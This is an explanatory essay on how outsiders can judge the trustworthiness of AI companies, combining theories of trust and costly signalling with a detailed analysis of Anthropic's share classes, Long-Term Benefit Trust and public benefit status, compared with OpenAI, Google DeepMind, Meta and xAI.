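# Judging whether an AI organisation is trustworthy: evidence from governance, incentives, commitments and conduct

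## What trustworthiness means and what counts as evidence of it

An AI company is trustworthy to the extent that it is able and disposed to do what other people rely on it to do. Trustworthiness matters most for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Customers give them private documents, and governments buy their systems. People who have never used a chatbot depend on them too, because a model that helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers harms patients who had no say in its release. Test results, contracts and internal arguments mostly stay private, so outsiders judge the companies from partial evidence, much of it supplied by the companies themselves.

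An outsider can look at who owns a company, who can overrule whom and who profits if a product ships, as well as what the company has promised and done. To interpret this evidence, it helps to know what trustworthiness means, a question philosophers and management researchers have studied for decades.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone, while trustworthiness is a property of the one they rely on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out. People can trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers, so a survey that finds high public trust in an AI company measures the public's attitude, not the company's trustworthiness. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill put trustworthiness first in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, saying that it "is what we have to judge" and that trust is the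 response. Her BBC essay *A Point of View* explains that this is hard to judge because untrustworthy people have to pass for trustworthy ones, so they withhold evidence, doctor it or bury it under publicity.

Theorists disagree about what makes someone trustworthy. The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), attributes it to self-interest. On his account, which he called encapsulated interest, a company is trustworthy toward a customer when it wants to keep the customer and so counts the customer's interests among its own. This fits ordinary commerce well, but it handles badly a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants them nearby for his sexual daydreams. He has every reason to keep the relationship going, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified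 as long as they never find out. An AI company likewise has a commercial reason to respect those interests that its customers can see it respecting, and it lacks even that reason toward someone who will never be a customer. *Finding Trust in Government* also disputes Hardin's account, arguing that people can trust a government without being able to calculate its representatives' interests.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that an agent is trustworthy in some respect if it meets its commitments in that respect, whatever its motives. This account suits companies, whose motives are hard to determine, and makes their published promises central. It also lets a company count as trustworthy by promising very little. Andrew Kirton objected that keeping a commitment can still leave someone feeling betrayed. In his story, an enlisted sailor was struggling in the water after his ship had sunk.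 He felt betrayed when the rescuers followed their duty to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats.

An organisation can be "able and disposed to do what one is relied on to do" whatever its motive. Motive still matters as evidence, because a disposition that rests on fear of a fine will last about as long as the fine does. A company can also meet this definition without having a mind. In a doctoral thesis on trust in business, Clark (2024) ties the trustworthiness of a business to an obligation that arises when someone offers her own reliability as a reason. AI companies do something similar whenever they advertise safety to win customers, but the people who made the offer may leave. A company's disposition depends on who holds its senior posts, what rules bind them and what they stand to gain, and all of these can change within a year.

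### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reviewed existing research and reduced a long list of proposed qualities to three.

Ability is the set of skills that lets someone have influence in a particular domain. A company that cannot secure its servers will leak data even if its intentions are good.

Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who relies, apart from any profit in it.

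An organisation has integrity if it holds to principles that the people relying on it find acceptable. People infer integrity from consistent past actions, credible reports by others, and whether the organisation does what it says. Consistency alone is not enough, because a firm that openly sought profit at any cost would be consistent, yet most people would still say it lacked integrity.

The three vary separately and by degree, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who knows the profession thoroughly and has a reputation for honesty, but has no attachment to a junior employee. The employee might well hesitate to admit a mistake to this mentor.

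Benevolence is the hardest of the three for an outsider to assess. Mayer and colleagues expect people to rely at first on what third parties report about integrity, and to learn about benevolence through repeated dealings. Most members of the public never get past that first stage with an AI company. O'Neill's list for business, in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, is honesty, competence and reliability. It omits goodwill, which is reasonable when people are judging an organisation they don't know well.

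The model was built for one specific party trusting another inside an organisation, and it was published with a warning that it might not apply in other settings. It also concerns perceived qualities, which can differ from actual ones. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) reports a 14-month field study of employees' trust in top management. During a nine-month quasi-experiment within the study, a performance appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. The managers may have been no more trustworthy than before. An AI company could similarly win trust by creating an oversight committee that never alters a decision.

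### Trustworthy to do what, for whom and until when

The question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete. Mayer and colleagues add "trust them to do what?", and Hardin describes trust as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X". For a company whose leadership and market change quickly, the question should also specify a time period.

One thing a person might want to know about an AI company is whether it will keep her data private. She is a customer with a contract, and the company has to protect her data for as long as it stores her files. Useful evidence includes its history of breaches, its terms on keeping and reusing data, the quality of its security staff, and whether it earns money by exploiting what customers type. Privacy law gives her some protection even if the company has no goodwill. Because the company has to protect data every day, it also builds up a track record.

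The other question is whether the company will delay a profitable model that its own tests find dangerous. Anyone may be relying on it to do so, including people who have no contract with it and no way to learn what the tests found. The company may face this decision only once, under pressure from investors and rivals. A spotless privacy record is almost no evidence of how it will decide. More relevant are who makes the release decision, what those people lose by waiting, whether the company runs its tests early enough for a bad result to affect the decision, and what it did the last time safety and revenue conflicted.

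Events at Anthropic in early 2026 show how much a company's trustworthiness can depend on which commitment is being judged. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development where adequate safeguards were missing. According to the technology news site The Next Web, the new version commits it to matching competitors' safety efforts but no longer to exceeding them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Days later the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be given that label, because of a dispute over its refusal to allow military use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had thus weakened its pause commitment but kept its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's response. A single grade for its trustworthiness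 would average the two and so would not help people who rely on one or the other.

### Two families of evidence

Structural evidence consists of facts about ownership, decision rights, financial incentives and conflicts of interest. A decision right is the power to make, block or reverse a given decision, or to appoint and remove the people who make it. A conflict of interest is a private stake that could pull a decision-maker away from the duty of the post. Reading this evidence takes a few terms of company law:

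- A company's **board** is the group with final authority over its management. It hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.
- A **director** is a member of the board. Shareholders normally elect directors, though a company's founding documents can give some of those seats to others.
- A **fiduciary duty** is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors owe the company care in their decisions and loyalty ahead of their own interests.
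- A **share class** is a group of shares with the same rights. Classes can differ in votes per share or in the right to elect directors, so the people who own most of a company may not control it; Anthropic, for instance, has a class through which trustees without a financial stake elect part of the board.
- A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a public purpose that it has written into its charter.

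The case for starting with an organisation's structure is that the hard decisions have not happened yet. Nobody has a record of how a company behaves when a model worth billions fails a safety test, but outsiders can often find out who would decide and what they would gain. Structure also remains in place if founders who meant their promises are later outvoted. Founding documents, where they are public, are harder to rewrite than a blog post.

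The second family of evidence consists of stated commitments and observed conduct. A stated commitment is a public promise, policy or declaration of values. Observed conduct is what the organisation and its products have done, including how it handled things that went wrong. The argument for using this evidence is that formal powers may never be used, and good people sometimes run badly designed institutions well. Conduct shows how an organisation is disposed to act in practice. Commitments have little force by themselves, but they set a standard in advance, so outsiders can later compare what the organisation did with what it said, without arguing about what it had meant to do.

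Mayer and colleagues point out that when strong controls govern someone's behaviour, good conduct may reflect the controls, so observers learn little about character from it. If a regulator requires a safety report, publishing it shows that the company obeys that regulator. That is enough for someone who only needs the report, but it is weak evidence of how the company will act where no rule applies.

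### How far a piece of evidence should move a judgement

Evidence of either kind rarely settles whether an organisation is trustworthy, but it can make trustworthiness more or less probable. *The practice of trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who also defined trust in terms of probability. On his definition, we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, for us to consider cooperating with them.

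The likelihood ratio measures how much a fact should shift that probability. It is the probability of seeing the fact if the company is trustworthy in the relevant respect, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company is not. The rule for using it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

How strongly an act indicates trustworthiness depends on how much more likely trustworthy companies are to perform it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy companies, and that 90 of the trustworthy ones and 80 of the untrustworthy ones would sign a certain safety pledge. Learning that a company signed raises the probability that it is trustworthy from 50% to 53%, because 90 of the 170 signatories are trustworthy. Now suppose 40 of the trustworthy companies and 10 of the untrustworthy ones would perform some other act. Learning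 that a company performed it raises the probability to 80%. This act is much better evidence than the pledge, even though most trustworthy companies don't perform it.

| What the observer sees | If trustworthy | If not | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 22% |
| Declines to sign | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
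| Performs the act | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Has the chance and does not | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% | 14% |

Refusing to sign the easy pledge changes the estimate much more than signing it does, because nearly everyone signs. People can also agree on the evidence and still disagree about the company if they started from different estimates. A sceptic who begins at 20% and accepts every figure in the table ends at 50% after the act, while the neutral observer ends at 80%.

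In practice the percentages come from judgement, since nobody has a sample of AI companies already sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Most real disputes concern the second column. If 30% of untrustworthy firms would perform the act, perhaps because it brings good publicity, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33 and the neutral observer stops at 57%. Anyone who cites an act in a company's favour should therefore be ready to say why a worse company would not have done the same. (Several facts about one company are seldom independent, so multiplying their ratios together takes extra care.)

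The required probability that an organisation is trustworthy depends on what is at stake. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person acts on trust when it exceeds the risk she perceives. Gambetta and Hamill's *Streetwise* studies taxi drivers, for whom misjudging a passenger can be fatal. An 80% chance that a company is trustworthy may be enough for using its model to write a shopping list, but far too low if the model could help someone build a weapon.

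### Cheap talk and costly signals

The pledge in the example is weak evidence because an untrustworthy company loses almost nothing by signing it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome, as when a driver signals a left turn, but not when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that, in international conflict, a person cannot credibly reveal private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff.

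Michael Spence described a remedy in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see which applicants are able. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, regardless of education. An amount y of education costs an able worker y/2 and a less able worker y. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is y, a less able worker who meets it is left with 2 − y, which is less than 1 if y is above 1. An able worker is left with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the able workers to get the education, so employers can identify them even though education doesn't make them more productive.

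A large expense helps distinguish trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones only if it costs the untrustworthy ones more, after counting what each gets in return. A company that spends heavily on a safety team may be sincere, or it may be trying to secure favourable regulation. If the spending is equally worthwhile for both kinds of company, it doesn't help tell them apart. Delaying a model's release can in principle do so, because even if two companies forgo the same revenue, the one that cares about the harm gets a reduction in harm that it values.

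In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described another way to be believed, by giving up the freedom to back out. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to fight credible because it can no longer retreat. Unlike Spence's signal, which reveals what someone is already like, this kind of commitment changes what they will do. An outsider may care more about the commitment, because a contract that lets someone else block a company's dangerous release protects the public even if the company's managers are untrustworthy.

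CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report that Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, brings these ideas to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through, and it distinguishes four mechanisms:

- **Tying hands** means committing oneself before an audience that will object to a retreat, for example with a public promise to test models.
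- **Sunk costs** come at the outset and are gone, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them through later behaviour; the report's examples include investment in more interpretable models.

*Decoding Intentions* discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a comparable product, and classifies it as an installment cost. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, when the report appeared.

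CSET lists a promise to test models as a way of "tying hands", which means making a commitment that would be damaging to break. The damage depends on the audience, so the promise is weak evidence if nobody checks it or objects when the company drops it. CSET also cautions that observers misread signals and that companies may assess costs differently from governments.

Signals can lose their value, too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard prosocial signals are to fake, how their meaning depends on context and how perverse incentives change that meaning over time. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, summarises research on a later example from the labour market. When language models make well-written text easy for every job applicant to produce, employers lose a reliable sign of ability, wages fall by 5%, and the market shifts in favour of less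 able workers. Safety policies could lose value in the same way. The first company to publish one takes a risk that others have declined, but once all its competitors have published theirs, a company that follows is mostly avoiding questions.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release is harder to judge. The company published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It had concluded that the model's skill at cyberattack made broad release irresponsible, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, and it gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic gave up sales, which counts in its favour. But the announcement also advertised the model's power, the partners were the sort of customers any AI company wants, and a careless company might also have held back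 for fear of lawsuits. The strength of the decision as evidence of trustworthiness depends on how many careless companies would have done the same, and reasonable people can give very different estimates.

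## Tracing who can decide, and who can remove them

The people who held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have released it a month later, and someone else might have been able to replace them. An outsider who relies on such decisions needs to know who can reverse them and who can remove the people who make them. Company documents usually contain this information, though rarely in one place.

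A company's charter, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation, creates its classes of shares and sets how each class votes. The bylaws govern the board's meetings and committees. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public also files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, in which the company describes voting rights and warns investors about them. Private contracts among shareholders can change how these rules work in practice, so a reader also needs any "voting agreement" mentioned in the charter.

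### Five questions to ask of a charter

1. Who appoints the directors? Count the seats and write beside each one the class of shares that fills it. Then find out who casts that class's votes, and keep going until the answer is a list of people. A right to nominate a director is weaker than a right to elect one.
2. Who can remove them? Check whether removal needs a reason or anyone else's agreement. A body that can appoint directors but not remove them loses most of its hold on a director once the appointment is made.
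3. Who can amend or abolish these powers? Note the size of the vote and who could block it alone.
4. Who can go to court if the directors ignore the company's stated purpose? Many laws and charters set a minimum shareholding.
5. What do the overseers learn, and how soon? Nobody can stop a release that they hear about afterwards.

Anthropic is a good example because it had to describe its structure to investors. It filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026, later amended it, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a deal lawyer, notes that seven drafts are on the SEC's public database, so readers can see what the company changed between them.

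### Anthropic's shares and the founders' company

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains what each class votes on, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, adds details about who holds them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
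| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes Class T directors, and generally nothing else | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited special matters | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Founder LLC has seven members, all co-founders of Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of them can therefore direct a majority of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Protos also notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

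The 50.1% stays the same however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. According to The Legal 500, if the founders deadlock, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shares. The founders' control has no expiry date but will eventually end, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

According to The Legal 500, the first draft of Anthropic's filing had no founder share and left control with the trust, and a later amendment added the Class F share that gives the founders this power. This affects how far an outsider should rely on the structure, because the people who run the company were able to add a second centre of control shortly before selling shares.

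### Counting the seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Press reports disagree about how many of the company's seven directors it chooses. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) says that the trust chooses four and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) says that the trust chooses three and that the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

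Both counts fit the filing, in which Anthropic states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors and that these directors make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is four, which is NPR's number. The word "generally" allows for the exception that Ortutay describes, and thezvi also read the filing as making one of the Class T seats "trickier". The trust therefore formally has four seats but can fill only three of them freely. Its fourth seat goes to someone both the trust and the founders can accept, and the founders can fill the other three.

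The smaller number matters more in a contested vote. Suppose the trustees want the board to delay a model and the founders do not. The trustees can replace three of the seven directors with people who agree with them, but they need a fourth vote to carry a motion. That vote must come from the director in the shared seat, whom they cannot replace without the committee's consent. The founders cannot fill that seat on their own either, because the trust must nominate whoever holds it. The director in that seat may therefore decide the hardest questions Anthropic faces, and is also the most difficult to remove.

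Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is a controlled company and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, attributes that status to the trust's right to elect a majority of the board, while The Legal 500 links it to the founders' share. If UA.News is right, the trust's own power allows Amodei, a founder, to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

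A trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is left empty. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, well ahead of its September 2027 deadline, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. One of those directors resigned in May. In early October, the forum writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust had not yet replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trust therefore went about five months without the majority it was entitled to. Nothing suggests that the company caused the delay, because filling the seat was up to the trustees.

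### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit found nothing in the prospectus to change that. The board can dismiss him, so the trustees would have to work through directors, who owe their duties to the company and not to the trust.

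Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this a serious limit. He told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. Trustees who object to a decision can only try to replace the directors behind it, he said, and "they may not be able to remove a majority." His objection is strongest for quick decisions, such as a release that goes from test results to launch in a few weeks, because trustees would probably find, appoint and brief new directors too late.

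When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to focus on long-term matters, such as making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. On this view, the trust influences decisions in advance, because directors who know that the trustees appointed them and may reappoint them will give more weight to the public's interests. This is plausible, since ordinary shareholders influence boards in much the same way, but it works less well on directors who owe their seats to the founders.

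### How the founders and shareholders can undo the trust

The power to abolish an overseer can matter more than the overseer's own powers. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of its stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said the required supermajorities would increase as the trust gained power. It did not say how large they were.

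Critics on the forum LessWrong argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. If a few big investors could assemble the votes, they could take away the trustees' authority as soon as the trustees used it. In the version of the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent, and no clause let other shareholders override it. He concluded that the override mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Someone who had read only the charter would have thought the trust much safer than it was. loops also found references to an unpublished voting agreement that might have constrained the trust's choice of directors, and he called on Anthropic to publish both documents.

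The most important of these answers, who can dissolve the trust, became clear from disclosure around the listing. According to NPR, dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

The value of that second vote depends on which share classes take part. If the Class F share counted with its usual 50.1%, the seven founders would win on their own and the requirement would add nothing. Two people who have studied the filing imply that it does not work this way. thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also describes an alliance of founders and employees. Class E exists to give employees a vote on special matters. The most likely reading is that Class A and Class E shareholders vote, that the Class F share does not settle the result by itself,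 and that Class N and the trust's own share have no say. Anyone relying on the trust should check this in the charter and the trust agreement.

Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights." Employees own a large part of the company, so a long delay would cost many of them money. The founders and employees would not need to hold the vote if the trustees believed the alliance could win it.

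The unanimity requirement gives the trust some protection. Four founders can direct the Class F share on general matters, but a single founder can save the trust by refusing. The strength of this protection depends on how independent the seven founders are of each other. Two of them are brother and sister, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years. A disagreement serious enough to alarm the trustees might well divide the founders, or they might stay united, and outsiders have little evidence either way.

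The new rule gives founders more power, and investors less, than the 2023 terms did. A coalition of outside investors can no longer abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, which was the outcome critics had feared most. But the trust's survival now depends on the consent of the founders, the people it most needs to restrain.

### Anthropic's case for the design

Anthropic's argument begins with harm to people who have no contract with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that protect them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that, under ordinary company law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors are often paid partly in shares. This pushes a board toward the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust that votes but has nothing to gain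 when profits rise. It phased in the trust's powers because the design was untested.

Anthropic also wanted stability. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether they should expect something similar. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them that it could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening there. The trust reassures investors to the extent that it cannot suddenly remove the management, but the public needs it to be able to do so in an emergency.

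Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares. NPR reported that, on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

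The design is a strong check on outside shareholders but a much weaker one on the seven founders. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors, so a fund that wanted faster releases would have to persuade people it has no power to replace. The founders elect three directors, have a say over a fourth, and can dissolve the trust if they all agree and enough shareholders join them. The structure should therefore reassure someone who worries about investor pressure more than someone who worries about the founders' judgement.

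### What the trustees learn

Overseers depend on information from the people they oversee. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, and loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to directors or replace some of them, but it doesn't let them block the action. The requirement covers only the listed events. A decision to ship a model after an ambiguous safety test looks like ordinary business, and unless the list includes such decisions, the trustees will hear of them only if someone volunteers the information.

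Informal channels may fill part of this gap. The trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, and KSL describes a safety and risk committee on the board. Advice is useful only when the leaders ask for it in time and describe the problem accurately.

How well the trustees can use technical information depends on their backgrounds. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023, including Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Later appointments include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former Harvard dean. Anthropic (2026) stresses that the trustees hold no equity and come from a wide range of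 fields. thezvi objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The objection is not decisive, because the trustees can hire experts or question the company's researchers, but it suggests that they would rely heavily on others to explain what a dangerous test result meant.

### What public benefit status requires, and who can enforce it

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Gadinis explained the effect to Ortutay using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the valuation by the directors' advisers that, Gadinis said, refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk unfit to run a public forum. Directors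 of a public benefit corporation could have considered his fitness.

The law thus protects directors who sacrifice profit for the public but does much less to make them do so. Under Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors satisfy their duty if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A board that read its safety team's warning, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably meet that test. Under the section, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so directors whose wealth rises with each successful launch can still count as disinterested.

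Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Section 367 requires those suing to own, together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The market values Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so 2% would cost over $20 billion. Listing therefore cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of about ten thousand, and many investment funds can now bring a case. However, funds usually complain that a company has earned too little, and one could just as well use the statute to argue that directors gave the public's interests too much weight.

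Members of the public who own no stock cannot bring this kind of claim, although they may be able to sue over injuries under other laws. The trust also appears not to meet the threshold, because it holds only one share out of billions, and that share has no obvious market value since nobody can sell it. If so, the trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, could not ask a court to enforce the balance and would have to rely on its votes.

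Someone must also be able to enforce the trust agreement. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can complain if the trustees neglect their work. Under the terms its designers described in 2023, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Here too, the public has to depend on people with a financial interest to enforce the rules.

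Delaware requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, measured against standards the directors choose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company give up its public benefit status if the board proposes it and a majority of the voting stock agrees, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. By default, Anthropic's founders could provide that majority themselves, but they would need a fourth director's support for the board to propose the change.

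### The same questions at other companies

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders of its own. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks.

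Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of ten-vote shares. The Legal 500 reports that a plan to reorganise the company's stock to preserve his control has drawn a challenge in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company law disputes. Other shareholders can speak at Meta's annual meetings but cannot outvote him. The Straits Times reports that activists tried for years to raise children's safety at these meetings and that the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

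Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions that SpaceX now owns xAI, and The Straits Times describes SpaceX's listing as having concentrated power with Elon Musk. xAI was once a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status in 2024 without announcing it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the non-profit.

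| Company | Who appoints and removes the leadership | Who can change that | Who can sue over a public purpose | What overseers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust fills three board seats, founders three, and both must agree on one | All seven founders with a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million in stock | Trust gets notice of listed actions and advises leaders |
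| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Page and Brin hold most votes | Alphabet | Nobody, as Alphabet has no public benefit duty | Whatever executives report to Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of votes | Zuckerberg with the board, subject to court challenge | Nobody, for the same reason | Whatever executives report to Meta's board |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | SpaceX | Nobody, now that xAI has dropped its benefit status | Whatever executives report to SpaceX's board |
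| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general | Shareholders above Delaware's threshold, and attorneys general over the Foundation's duties | Foundation's safety committee reviews releases and can halt them |

Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can sue over ordinary breaches of duty, such as self-dealing, but they cannot ask a court to make the directors weigh the public's interests against profit.

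On paper, OpenAI's Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints the whole board instead of part of it, its safety committee can stop a release directly, and public officials can take it to court. But it also has two weaknesses that the trust doesn't. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the business after the restructuring, so it gains when the business does. Nearly all its directors also sat on the board they were supposed to supervise, so if they used their power to remove that board's members, they would mostly be removing themselves.

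Meta and xAI have the simplest arrangements. Zuckerberg has the final say on whether Meta delays a dangerous model, and Musk has it at xAI. This can help safety, since a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse a profitable release without fearing for his job. But nobody inside the company can overrule him if he chooses badly, so any judgement of the company's trustworthiness has to rest mostly on evidence about his character and past decisions.

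### What formal powers cannot show

A charter shows who has the final say in a dispute, but not whether they would use that power. Trustees may hesitate to remove a director they know and like, or may doubt their own judgement about a technical risk. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley can sincerely believe they are working for humanity's good and so fail to ask how anyone should measure public benefit. Sharing the founders' outlook is not a legal conflict of interest, but trustees who do might approve nearly everything the founders propose.

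A lack of open conflict is also hard to interpret. If an AI company's overseers have never removed a director or blocked a release, their power may be working well, with managers dropping their riskiest plans because they expect a refusal. Or the managers may have learned that the overseers never refuse. Outsiders would see the same charter and record in either case, and only a serious disagreement is likely to show which explanation is right.

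## Testing whether formal powers work in a conflict

OpenAI had a serious disagreement of this kind in November 2023. On a Friday, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, using a power nobody disputed it had. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

An overseer's formal powers come from the law and the company's founding documents. A power is usable only if the overseer can exercise it without losing more than the decision gains. That depends on who could respond by harming the company or the overseer. Employees can leave, investors can withhold money, suppliers can withhold computing power, and anyone with legal standing can sue. It also depends on how much they would hurt themselves by doing so, because overseers can discount a threat that would mostly hurt the person making it.

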